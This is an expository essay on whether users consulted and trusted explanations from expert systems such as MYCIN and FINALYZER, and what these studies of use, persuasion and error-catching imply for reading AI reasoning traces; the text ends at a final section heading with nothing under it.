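# Whether users consulted and trusted expert-system explanations, and what that means for reading AI reasoning

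## How expert systems explained their advice, and why users were expected to want it

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice by applying rules taken from human experts. In the 1970s and 1980s, such programs advised people on medical diagnosis, financial planning and legal requirements. Many had an explanation facility, which showed users why the program requested information or how it reached its advice. Builders took it for granted that users needed one. In the 1980s, researchers in information systems and human factors began to test that assumption. They studied whether people open explanations, and whether explanations change their minds, improve their decisions or help them catch bad advice. Their findings matter again because language models now write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and people read this text to check on the model.

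### A consultation with MYCIN

The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to identify the organism behind an infection and recommend drugs. Its medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules. Under one rule, if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a common laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

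Rules form chains, because the conclusion of one can be a condition of another. MYCIN worked through these chains backwards. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, tried the rules that could settle it, and turned each open condition into a new goal. When no rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor. A consultation was therefore a long series of questions followed by advice, and the doctor could not easily see the purpose of any one question.

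*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. Fourteen questions in, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN restates the question in full and explains that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists the conditions of Rule 037 that already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

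When the doctor types WHY a second time, MYCIN moves one level up and shows that it needs the category to identify the organism, using Rule 003. The doctor then types HOW with the number of the condition about oxygen, and MYCIN shows that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". When the doctor types HOW for the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" with the number of the question.

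Both commands use a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node holds a goal, the question the program asked the user, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed. The program answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, which a fairly crude routine matched against about 50 patterns. The routine could even explain why MYCIN had not made a particular decision, by finding what had blocked the rules that would have led to it.

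### Four kinds of explanation

Everything MYCIN printed in that exchange was a rule trace, an explanation that lists the rules and facts the system used. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, classes WHY and HOW as rule traces and distinguishes two other kinds of explanation, justification and strategy. The table below takes its examples of all three from Southwick, who uses a car-repair program that concludes that a clogged fuel filter stopped the engine. A deep explanation, as later researchers used the term, would be a short text on fuel filters in general.

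| Kind | What it gives the user | For the clogged fuel filter | Usual label in later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | The rules and facts the system used | You reported that the engine spluttered, and a rule links that symptom to the filter | How |
| Justification | The domain knowledge or cause that makes a rule or conclusion sound | A clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor, so the engine fails | Why |
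| Strategic explanation | The system's overall plan for solving the problem | There are three subsystems to check, and the symptoms pointed to the fuel system, so it came first | Strategic |
| Deep explanation | General domain knowledge about a concept, not tied to the case in hand | What a fuel filter is and what it does in any engine | Deep |

Researchers did not use the labels for explanations consistently. MYCIN's WHY command produces a rule trace. In the experiments of the 1990s, such as the one Dhaliwal describes in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, users could open Why, How and Strategic explanations, and a Why explanation was roughly a justification. A result in favour of Why explanations in one of those studies is therefore not evidence in favour of MYCIN's WHY command.

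The meaning of "deep" has also varied. Southwick uses it for what the table calls a justification. Nakatsu and Benbasat (2003) apply it to texts on the domain principles that underlie a system's recommendations, which is close to both senses. Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* uses it for explanations of domain concepts, which themselves came in Why, How and Strategic versions.

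### What a rule trace guaranteed, and what it left out

Rule traces were useful because the program generated them from the record of its own run. A HOW answer showed rules that had fired, and a WHY answer showed the rule the program was currently trying, whose conditions might not all have been checked yet. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts this with "canned text", messages that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the program. If someone changes the code but forgets to update the message, the two no longer match. An explanation generated directly from the code cannot become outdated in this way.

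An expert system's explanation can still be close to unreadable. Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its account of how it had checked a patient's thyroid function was largely bookkeeping. The program had added a condition to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A doctor had to guess from this that the dose was going down.

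Swartout's main complaint was that the program could not justify what it did. For example, it lowered the digitalis dose for patients with high blood calcium, but could not explain that calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the natural pacemaker. The programmer needed that fact to write the code, but the code runs without it, just as, in Swartout's comparison, a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

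Informal trials that Swartout held in the spring of 1979 give some evidence that users felt the gap. Medical students and fellows ran the program and put their questions aloud to Swartout, who tried to answer them. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which its explanation routines could handle. Others asked why a temporary reduction in the dose was a good idea, which the routines could not explain (surgery was coming, and surgery can raise sensitivity to the drug). One user was unsure what "stable" renal function meant in the program. The trials are a useful guide to what people wonder about, but weak evidence that people would ask unprompted, since Swartout had told them to ask and was there to reply.

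Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, ran into the same gap when trying to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. The explanations could teach students surprisingly little. For example, one rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include that reason, so a trace can show only the rule itself.

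The strategy was missing as well. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore often considered one thing before another only because someone had entered that rule first. In other places the order made medical sense. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it asked whether the cause was bacterial, because whoever wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order, but the program did not include the reason for it.

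Clancey doubted that the experts had reasoned through the steps missing from the rules. Physicians who had to justify rules they themselves followed often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had taken. If he was right, justifying a rule takes a separate body of knowledge that a longer trace would not contain. A justification also has no natural stopping point, since the account of tetracycline, if continued far enough, ends in the theory of chemical bonds.

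A justification can satisfy people without being true. For a long time, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but Clancey notes that it remains a handy way to remember the rule.

Builders therefore had to choose between a rule trace, which accurately showed what the program had done but might not help the user, and a justification, which might help a great deal but describe nothing the program had done. Swartout addressed this with XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program from stated medical facts and principles and recorded how it derived the code from them. A justification drawn from that record at least described the actual basis of the program's design.

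### Where the belief in users' need came from

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's own history of this work, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the group realized that the same display might be useful to doctors if it were in English. In 1973 Gorry, a researcher in the MIT group, published an essay arguing that a program had to explain its actions in terms experts could understand if they were to use and improve it directly. The MYCIN group, at Stanford, found the point "immediately intuitive" and extended it from the people who build such systems to the doctors who would consult them. Randall Davis turned RULE into a WHY command and added a HOW command. The group did not formally study the intuition until almost ten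 years later.

Looking back, the group gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two rested on physicians' moral and legal responsibility for what they do to a patient. Physicians must therefore understand a recommendation before they act on it, and sometimes they need to be persuaded that it is right. Swartout put more weight on checking the system, because rules of thumb fail in unusual cases. He argued that a suspicious user should be able to inspect the method and the reasons for it, and that an explanation can help a user discover that a case lies outside the system's competence.

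Persuading users can conflict with helping them check the advice, because a persuasive explanation may win them over even when the advice is wrong. Southwick warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion but give them no way to refute it. Southwick proposed testing explanations by whether the user could act on the system's conclusion or refute it.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reported the formal study, a questionnaire answered by 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41% who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors. One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a computer consultant should or should not do, and the physicians rated each on a five-point scale from strong disagreement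 (−2) to strong agreement (+2).

The doctors' strongest demand was that systems be able to explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians, which averaged 1.42. Portability and ease of access averaged 1.14. The demands that a system never make an error in treatment planning (−0.25) and never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom. Doctors who had not signed up for the tutorial made much the same demands as those who had. Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the form again afterwards, and their demands had risen overall, but the ranking had not changed. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

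That conclusion goes further than the questions support. The physicians rated each statement separately, and nobody asked them to trade some accuracy for an explanation. The two statements about error required perfection, which a sensible doctor does not expect of a human colleague either, so the low scores reveal little about how much ordinary accuracy mattered. The physicians also had close ties to one medical school, so Teach and Shortliffe admit that they cannot generalise with certainty, although they say they see no reason to expect a markedly different result nationwide.

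The survey's larger limitation is that it recorded what physicians said they wanted, not what they did. Nearly half of them (46%) had no experience with computers. A doctor can sincerely want a system that can explain its advice but never type WHY to ask for an explanation.

Later writers tended to overlook this distinction. The MYCIN group's history treats the survey as confirmation of the early intuition (and gives the number of physicians as 200). More than twenty years later, *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) cites the survey for a claim about behavior, that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice when they cannot understand how the machine reached it. Yet in 1993 Dhaliwal wrote that there was still no evidence that users of expert systems used the explanations or benefited from them.

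## What Gregor and Benbasat's review predicted, and how studies measured use, trust and accuracy

Six years after Dhaliwal's remark, there were enough experiments for Gregor and Benbasat (1999) to review in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*. They interpreted the results with three existing theories, about mental effort, learning and argument. They also wrote for designers of newer software, including the help functions in word processors, who seemed to them to be neglecting lessons that earlier researchers had learned. Most of the evidence came from expert systems, so the advice for other designers was an extrapolation.

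### Effort and learning

According to the theory of cognitive effort, people open an explanation when they expect the gain to exceed the time and attention needed to find and read it. Suppose a loan officer sees a one-in-twenty chance that an explanation will change a decision, and a changed decision would save an hour of work later. The expected gain is three minutes, so the officer should open an explanation that takes one minute and skip one that takes five.

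In this calculation, users guess how much they will gain from an explanation before they read it. An officer who feels sure that a wrong recommendation is right expects to gain nothing, so he or she doesn't open the explanation that might have exposed the mistake.

Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, compared explanations that appeared automatically with explanations that users had to request, and inferred from the differences that even a single keystroke may affect whether someone looks. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important*, interviewed 21 people about low-stakes intelligent systems already in everyday use. For them, the effort of viewing an explanation tended to outweigh the expected benefit. In a two-week diary study with 14 participants, only 7% of the entries expressed a wish for an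 explanation. A single suggestion from such a system usually matters little, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people want explanations in medicine or lending.

Gregor connected the effort theory with the "production paradox", a pattern researchers had seen in online help. People with work to finish will not stop to learn the software, even when learning it would soon save more time than it took. Users should therefore want explanations more when they have to solve a problem together with the program, because the explanation then helps them finish their work.

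Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, had already worked out what theories of learning implied for explanations. They borrowed the terms feedforward, for explanations that come before the program gives its advice, and feedback, for those that come after. In a loan case, a text on what the current ratio measures (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) is feedforward if the officer can read it while looking at the raw figures. An account of how the program concluded that the company is short of cash is feedback.

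The timing of an explanation probably affects how readers can use it. Feedforward can help them form their own opinion and then compare the advice with it. Readers of feedback can check the reasoning, but they already know the program's answer and read the explanation as a case for it.

Dhaliwal and Benbasat also proposed a framework for experiments. In it, they listed three factors that might determine how much people use explanations: the user's expertise, the types of explanation available, and how far the user agrees with the system. They also distinguished four kinds of effect: on how people use explanations, what they learn, their opinion of the system, and the judgments they make. Separating these effects was wise because Dhaliwal's own experiment found that accuracy and rated usefulness did not change together.

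Learning theory also suggests that novices should benefit more from explanations than experts. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, drew on the psychologist John Anderson's account of skill, in which learners first collect facts about a task, then combine them into procedures, and finally carry out the procedures with very little conscious thought. Novices are still working deliberately and can use explanations, while experts work almost automatically and are less likely to consider outside advice at all.

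### Toulmin's model of argument

Effort and learning help predict whether people will read an explanation. Gregor and Benbasat used the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin to predict whether an explanation will convince them. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin divided arguments into more parts than the premises and conclusion of formal logic.

Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Toulmin, present the parts of his model as replies to a challenger. When someone makes a claim, the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", and the answer gives the data. The challenger then asks "How do you get there?", and the answer is a warrant, a general statement that permits the step from data like these to a claim like this. If the challenger asks of the warrant "Why do you think that?", the answer is its backing. Toulmin added a qualifier, which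 marks how strongly the data support the claim, and a rebuttal, which names the exceptions.

The table shows Toulmin's own example, as retold in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009), beside MYCIN's rule about tetracycline. The rule and the reason for it are real, but the patient and the exception are invented.

| Part | Toulmin's example | The tetracycline rule |
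|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | This patient should not get tetracycline |
| Datum | Harry was born in Bermuda | The patient is six years old |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Children under eight should not get tetracycline |
| Backing | Statutes and other legal provisions | The drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth |
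| Qualifier | Presumably | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | Unless his parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Unless the infection threatens the child's life and no other drug will work |

A rule trace supplies the claim, the datum and the warrant, and MYCIN's certainty factors serve as a qualifier. The trace lacks backing, which a justification supplies. Gregor and Benbasat therefore predicted that explanations with adequate justification would be more persuasive. They expected users to trust these explanations more, agree with them more, be more satisfied with them and accept them more readily. The effect might extend to the system as a whole.

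Toulmin was challenging the belief, common among philosophers at the time, that every significant argument can take a strictly formal shape. The model was not meant as a theory of persuasion. Verheij quotes the preface to the 2003 edition, in which Toulmin denies having set out "to expound a theory of rhetoric or argumentation". Only experiments could settle whether people find a fuller argument more convincing.

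Toulmin also held that acceptable backing differs from field to field. A system of classification can back the statement that whales are mammals, statutes can back the statement about Bermudans, and statistics can back a statement about the religion of Saudi Arabians. If Toulmin is right, the kind of justification that satisfies a pharmacologist may not satisfy a loan officer, and a result about explanations in one profession may not apply to another.

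A more serious problem is that an argument can have every part and still be wrong. The old story that bacteria eat the glucose in spinal fluid, for example, had the right form for backing. The rebuttal may be the most useful part for someone trying to catch bad advice, because it states when the rule fails. A program that left out the rebuttals and printed only reasons supporting its advice would produce the kind of explanation Southwick warned about.

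### The review's conclusions

Gregor and Benbasat concluded that explanations are important to users when they notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack specific knowledge they need to do their part of the problem-solving. A doctor notices an anomaly, for example, when the program names a different organism from the one the doctor expected. A doctor who does not know what MYCIN means by "facultative" lacks the knowledge needed to answer a question about it.

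They also concluded that suitably designed explanations had improved performance and learning and had given users a better opinion of the system. But people apparently would not use explanations that took "too much" effort to get. They therefore advised designers to show explanations automatically if this didn't get in the user's way, or otherwise to put them behind hypertext links, and to write them for the specific case rather than in general terms.

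The gains in performance and learning have better support than the benefits of Toulmin's model. Gregor and Benbasat reported the gains as study findings, but wrote only that the benefits "should" occur. The advice to display explanations automatically would save users a keystroke, but they would still have to read the text.

The conclusion about anomalies matters for catching errors. Users who look for an explanation when something seems odd will check surprising advice, even when it is right, but they have no reason to check a plausible mistake.

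### What the measures recorded

To test such predictions, researchers had to measure several things that are easy to confuse. Mao used several measures together. Computer logs counted the explanations each person requested, by type and by when in the work they requested them. Logs are objective and easy to collect, but they show only that a participant opened an explanation, not whether they read it.

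Mao therefore also had people think aloud as they worked. This can reveal why someone wanted an explanation and whether it cleared up the difficulty. But people who must talk through a task may work more deliberately than they otherwise would.

The set-up of an experiment can also affect how easy it is to make a request. Nah and Benbasat had people work in groups of three in front of a large monitor. A "chauffeur" operated the program and opened a screen when the group asked for it aloud, so that no member could dominate by controlling the mouse. Members didn't have to click, but anyone who asked had to reveal to two colleagues that they wanted to know. The number of requests from such a group is hard to compare with the number from a person working alone.

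Measuring a change of belief requires the user's opinion before and after. Nah and Benbasat's participants judged a loan application alone, then as a group with the program, and then alone again. Every group had the program, so the shift from the first judgment to the second combines the program's influence with that of the other two group members.

Studies measured trust and usefulness with questionnaires. Nah and Benbasat asked participants to rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). All eight were about the program as a whole, and none mentioned its explanations. Some concerned the quality of the group's work, but others concerned speed, ease, control and productivity, so a user could rate a program highly just because it was convenient. Answers to the eight statements were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), which is good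 evidence that the questionnaire captured a single attitude but doesn't show whether that attitude was correct.

### FINALYZER and its score

Accuracy depends on who decides what is correct, though it seems the measure least open to such doubts. In several of the best-known experiments, the design of one program determined what counted as correct. That program, FINALYZER, helped users assess a company's application for a commercial loan. It came from Dhaliwal's 1993 study, and *Use of hypertext to provide explanations in knowledge-based systems* (Mao, Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1994) described a version with hypertext links between its conclusions and the financial concepts behind them.

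Nah and Benbasat fully describe how the program worked. Six senior financial analysts, with 12 to 23 years of related experience, thought aloud while studying a hypothetical company called Canacom. The researchers turned the analysts' reasoning into smaller analyses of topics such as liquidity (whether the company can pay its short-term debts), capital structure and profitability. For each one, the user could see a list of the relevant concepts, then the company's financial ratios, and then the program's conclusions.

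Every conclusion had a Why, a How and a Strategic explanation, and the Why explanation covered the conclusion's importance. The deep explanations covered the financial concepts. For a ratio, the How explanation defined it, the Why explanation gave the reason analysts use it, and the Strategic explanation related it to other concepts.

FINALYZER was a simulation, so its How explanations were presumably what Swartout called canned text. Two accounting professors, three doctoral students and two junior analysts tried it, and none noticed that it was not a fully working expert system. An experiment with a simulation can still show how people respond to explanations, but it cannot test whether a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the answer, helps people more than an unfaithful one.

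Participants received five years of Canacom's financial statements, the ratios, and the size and purpose of the loan. They then rated the company from 1 to 10 on six measures: liquidity, long-term solvency, use of assets, the value of its stock as collateral, the quality of its financial management, and the quality of its operating management. FINALYZER provided analyses and explanations, but participants had to work out the ratings themselves.

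The six analysts whose knowledge had gone into the program rated the same six things. They settled their differences by a two-round Delphi process, a procedure in which experts answer, learn how the others answered, and then revise. Nah and Benbasat took the agreed ratings as the "correct" ones. A user's score is the total distance from them:

D = |G₁ − S₁| + |G₂ − S₂| + … + |G₆ − S₆|

G is the user's rating (in Nah and Benbasat's experiment, the group's) and S is the source experts' rating of the same item. A lower D means closer agreement, and 0 means that all six ratings match. With invented ratings, the calculation looks like this:

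| Item | Source experts | User before | Distance | User after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Long-term solvency | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Use of assets | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Stock as collateral | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Financial management | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Operating management | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **D** | | | **12** | | **4** |

The user's score has improved by 8 points. If the experts were wrong about liquidity and the company deserved a 7, then the user began with the right rating and moved 2 points away from it, but D still counts this as an improvement of 2.

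Canacom was fictional, so there was no real loan outcome to check users' judgments against. They could only be compared with the judgments of the experts whose reasoning the program displayed. Any explanation that drew users toward the program's view would lower D, whether it taught them something or sounded authoritative. Nah and Benbasat acknowledge this and call their measure "congruence", meaning agreement with the source experts. Dhaliwal and Mao reported "accuracy", but their users were judging financial cases with versions of the same program.

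The quality of a company's management has no exact value to look up, but six experienced analysts who have settled on a rating are probably closer to a sensible answer than a student is. A fall in D is therefore reasonable evidence that a novice's judgment has improved.

Agreement with the source experts is weaker evidence when the user is also an expert. One professional in Nah and Benbasat's experiment objected to FINALYZER's conclusion that Canacom was accepting a lower asset turnover (less in sales for each dollar of assets) in return for a higher profit margin. The professional agreed that turnover was low, but said that this need not be the cause of the higher margin and might simply be bad management. An explanation should make this kind of scrutiny possible, but if the scrutiny leads to a rating different from the source experts', it lowers the score.

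### Accuracy can rise while users catch fewer errors

Accuracy can mislead even when a researcher knows the right answers. In a second invented case, an expert system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one counts as handling it correctly.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
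|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Agreement with the system (of 100) | 70 | 90 |
| Handled correctly (of 100) | 70 | 74 |

Explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 74, so a study that reported only accuracy would make them look successful. But the user now catches only 2 errors, down from 10. The gain comes entirely from accepting more of the good advice, and it outweighs the missed errors because good advice is four times as common as bad. A user who accepted everything without reading it would do better still, handling 80 cases correctly but catching no errors.

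The acceptance rates are worse than the totals suggest. Without explanations, the user accepts 75% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so the user's approval is some evidence that a recommendation is right. With explanations, the user accepts 90% of both, so approval is no longer evidence of that, and the user can no longer serve as a check on the system.

Whether the user is better off overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let rejecting a right recommendation do 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one do *c* units. The total harm is 20 + 10*c* without explanations and 8 + 18*c* with them, so the explanations do net harm when *c* is greater than 1.5. It may well be lower than that when the user is choosing a film to watch, but it could be far higher when the user is prescribing a heart drug.

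To detect this pattern, an experiment has to include wrong advice and report how often people accept it, separately from how often they accept right advice. FINALYZER's analyses were all in line with the source experts' ratings, so none of its advice counted as wrong under the score used.

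## When users asked for an explanation

An explanation can expose bad advice only if someone opens it, and in most expert systems users had to ask for it, for example by typing WHY or clicking a link. Much of the evidence on why users asked comes from the doctoral theses of Dhaliwal, Mao and Everett, finished between 1993 and 1995. All three ran laboratory experiments with simulated expert systems. There are far fewer records of what people did with expert systems in their daily work.

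### Dhaliwal's experiment

In Dhaliwal's experiment, 80 novices and experts in financial analysis judged a company's finances with the help of FINALYZER. Dhaliwal compared feedforward explanations (shown before the program's conclusions) with feedback explanations (shown after them). He wanted to know how much people used each type, what their use depended on, and whether using them improved people's judgments or their opinion of the program.

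People used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones. That makes sense if people look for an explanation when they have a question, because there is little to question before the program gives its conclusion. An officer who already knows what the current ratio measures has no reason to open a text about it, but once the program reports that the company is short of cash, the officer may well wonder why. The drawback is that feedforward explanations are the ones that could help users form their own opinions, and people mostly waited until they knew the program's answer.

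Users opened Why and How explanations significantly more often than Strategic ones. They may have had little interest in FINALYZER's overall plan, or they may already have known it. Nah and Benbasat describe the program's screens as following the normal procedure of financial analysis, with ratios first and judgments after, so anyone with training in accounting could see the plan without opening an explanation. MYCIN's doctors could not easily see a plan in its questions, and might have had more use for a Strategic explanation. The low use of Strategic explanations in FINALYZER is therefore a poor guide to how often people would use them in systems whose plan is hard to see.

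Expertise did not affect the proportion of explanations people opened, but it did affect which types they chose. The first result fits poorly with the learning theory, which predicts that novices have more to gain. Dhaliwal's abstract does not give figures for any of these differences or list the types each group preferred.

People who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgments but did not rate the program as more useful. People who used more feedforward explanations rated the program as more useful, but their judgments were no more accurate. Among the feedback explanations, Dhaliwal identified the Why type (roughly, a justification) as one that improved accuracy.

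Carefulness alone can't explain why accuracy was associated with reading one type of explanation but not the other. Participants chose how much to read, so careful people may have both read more and judged better. But careful people should also have read more feedforward explanations, and reading those was not associated with accuracy.

The scoring might have given feedback explanations an advantage. Dhaliwal may have measured accuracy by agreement with the source experts, as later studies with FINALYZER did. If so, feedback explanations supported the conclusions that were scored as correct, while a general text about the current ratio supported no particular conclusion.

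Whatever the cause, users rated the program more highly when they had read explanations, even though the explanations did not change the quality of their judgments. A designer who relied on those ratings would have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved users' judgments.

### Undecided users asked most

Dhaliwal's most interesting result was that people used the most explanations when they agreed moderately with the program, and the fewest when they agreed with it very much or very little.

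People who agreed with the system's conclusion made little use of explanations, understandably, since they saw nothing to check. But people who disagreed also made little use of them, which is a problem for Gregor and Benbasat's claim that anomalies prompt people to look for explanations. On that claim, use should keep rising as agreement falls, because a conclusion the user flatly rejects would seem to be the largest anomaly.

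The theory of cognitive effort explains this better. Suppose a loan officer thinks that one of the program's conclusions is right with probability *p*. Without reading the explanation, the officer accepts the conclusion if it seems more likely right than wrong and otherwise rejects it, so the chance of a mistake is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Suppose also that reading the explanation takes 5 minutes and would show for certain whether the conclusion is right, and that a mistake adds 30 minutes of later work. Both times are invented for this example.

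| Officer's confidence that the program is right | Chance of a mistake without reading | Expected saving from reading | Worth 5 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.5 minutes | No |
| 75% | 25% | 7.5 minutes | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 15 minutes | Yes |
| 25% | 25% | 7.5 minutes | Yes |
| 5% | 5% | 1.5 minutes | No |

The officer should read the explanation whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in six, which means whenever *p* is between about 17% and 83%. Reading is therefore most worthwhile at middle values of *p*, an inverted U that follows from effort alone. An officer who is sure that the program is wrong sees an error rather than a puzzle, and expects no more from the explanation than an officer who is sure that it is right.

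If this account is correct, the claim about anomalies is too broad. People would consult the explanation when an anomaly leaves them in doubt, but not when they have already made up their minds about it.

Other causes could produce the same curve. Agreeing with a program over a whole session is different from agreeing with one of its conclusions. Someone who disagreed with nearly everything may have dismissed the program early and so stopped reading its explanations. That wouldn't show how the same person reacts to a single strange conclusion from a program they otherwise respect.

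Reading explanations can also affect how much a user agrees with the program, though Dhaliwal treats agreement as something that affects the use of explanations. A user who at first rejected the program's conclusion might read many explanations and end up half convinced, and so appear in the middle of the curve with a high count. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by having the program present conclusions of known plausibility and counting the requests for explanation that each one drew.

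When users strongly disagree with advice, skipping the explanation makes them miss fewer errors than it may seem, because they will reject wrong advice anyway. The loss comes when the advice is right and the explanation might have changed their minds. Users who strongly agree with wrong advice accept it without reading the explanation. Dhaliwal's users opened explanations least when an explanation would have been their last chance to notice a mistake.

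### Links in the text

Mao's experiment varied how easily users could reach an explanation. In it, 26 experienced professionals and 29 undergraduate and graduate accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem. Some used a version of the program with hypertext explanations, and others used a version with conventional text. Both versions contained the same information, so any difference between the groups had to come from how people accessed it.

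Mao, Benbasat and Dhaliwal (1996), in *Enhancing explanations in knowledge-based systems with hypertext*, linked the program's conclusions to financial concepts, and also linked financial concepts and procedures to one another. Somebody reading a conclusion about liquidity could open the explanation of the current ratio directly from it, then move to a related ratio. They based this design on theories of learning. They expected people to understand a concept better if they read its explanation while using the concept, and they wanted to give the program's conclusions a rich context.

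Both students and professionals requested significantly more deep explanations (general texts about a financial concept) when they had the links. Users in the hypertext group requested about 37% of these while making a judgment and the rest apart from any particular judgment. So even with a link in every conclusion, most of this reading was closer to studying a concept than to checking a conclusion.

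The links also changed which explanations people requested. How explanations made up about 28% of the deep explanations requested in the group with conventional text and 42% in the hypertext group. In FINALYZER, the How explanation for a financial concept was its definition, so the difference probably reflects people looking up terms they came across while reading a conclusion. Without a link, some of them would presumably have guessed the meaning or read on.

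Accuracy improved significantly more with hypertext. The additional explanations may have caused this, but the experiment varied the links, not how much people read, and links may help in other ways, such as by showing which concepts a conclusion depends on. The groups were also fairly small, with about 13 professionals and 14 or 15 students in each version if they were split evenly.

Even so, Mao's evidence about effort is better than Dhaliwal's evidence about agreement, because Mao controlled which version people used, while Dhaliwal did not assign participants to agree or disagree with the program.

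### What people said while they worked

Mao's participants, who thought aloud as they worked, consulted explanations mostly because they had trouble understanding the program's output, which seemed anomalous to them in various ways. Mao also found that recommendations could be hard to follow for people who did not know the concepts involved and had no easy way to look them up. Deep explanations helped most when the concepts were unfamiliar.

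Failing to understand a conclusion is different from disagreeing with it, which partly reconciles the claim about anomalies with the inverted U. Suppose the program concludes that a company accepts low asset turnover for the sake of a higher profit margin. A student who has forgotten what asset turnover is has no basis for disagreeing, but has good reason to look the term up. A professional who thinks the reasoning is mistaken already understands the conclusion. Users who are confused like the student probably belong near the middle of Dhaliwal's curve.

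According to Mao, experts and novices used explanations for different purposes. Experts asked for a much higher percentage of How explanations than novices did, and for fewer Why and Strategic explanations.

The anomalies in these records were things that looked odd to the reader, not necessarily errors. The records therefore help us understand why people asked for explanations when something puzzled them, but we can't use them to learn about mistakes that puzzled nobody.

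Newer studies of other software give mixed support to the claim about anomalies. *XNLI* (2023) tested a tool that answers typed questions about a data set and can show how it interpreted them. Participants viewed these explanations about equally often for results they had expected (125 of 149, or 84%) and results they had not (79 of 95, or 83%). But they went on to adjust the tool's interpretation more often when the result was unexpected (44%) than when it was expected (30%). The participants were trying out a new tool designed to show explanations, so they had a reason to look every time, which a busy analyst who had used it for months might not have.

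*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* reports interviews with experts who had worked with a software agent on decisions about patients. Five had read the agent's explanations, two of them only when they disagreed with a decision and three out of general curiosity. Two others found the pace uncomfortably high and seldom read any. One of them explained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

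Seven people are too few for percentages, but that remark describes a time pressure missing from the financial experiments. Reading an explanation takes time from the current case and from the cases still waiting, and a participant with one company to assess has no other cases waiting.

### One experiment, several publications

Mao's results reappear in papers written with Benbasat, so they are easy to count more than once. Mao and Benbasat's *Contextualized access to knowledge* (1998) presented a process-tracing study, which follows people's thinking as they work. The two published further papers in 2000 and 2001. Nah and Benbasat cite the 2001 paper for the finding that novices requested more deep explanations than experts and ended up closer to the source experts.

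The three papers very probably draw on the experiment in the thesis. They share its subject, its method and its comparison of novices with professionals, and they also use a simulated adviser on financial analysis. It is safest to treat the thesis and the papers as one experiment with 55 participants, because treating them as separate confirmations would probably mean counting the same people four times.

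Dhaliwal ran a separate experiment with its own 80 participants, but it was not fully independent of Mao's. Both took place at the University of British Columbia and used versions of FINALYZER, and Benbasat worked with both researchers. If something peculiar to FINALYZER made people open explanations, it would affect both sets of results.

### A single keystroke

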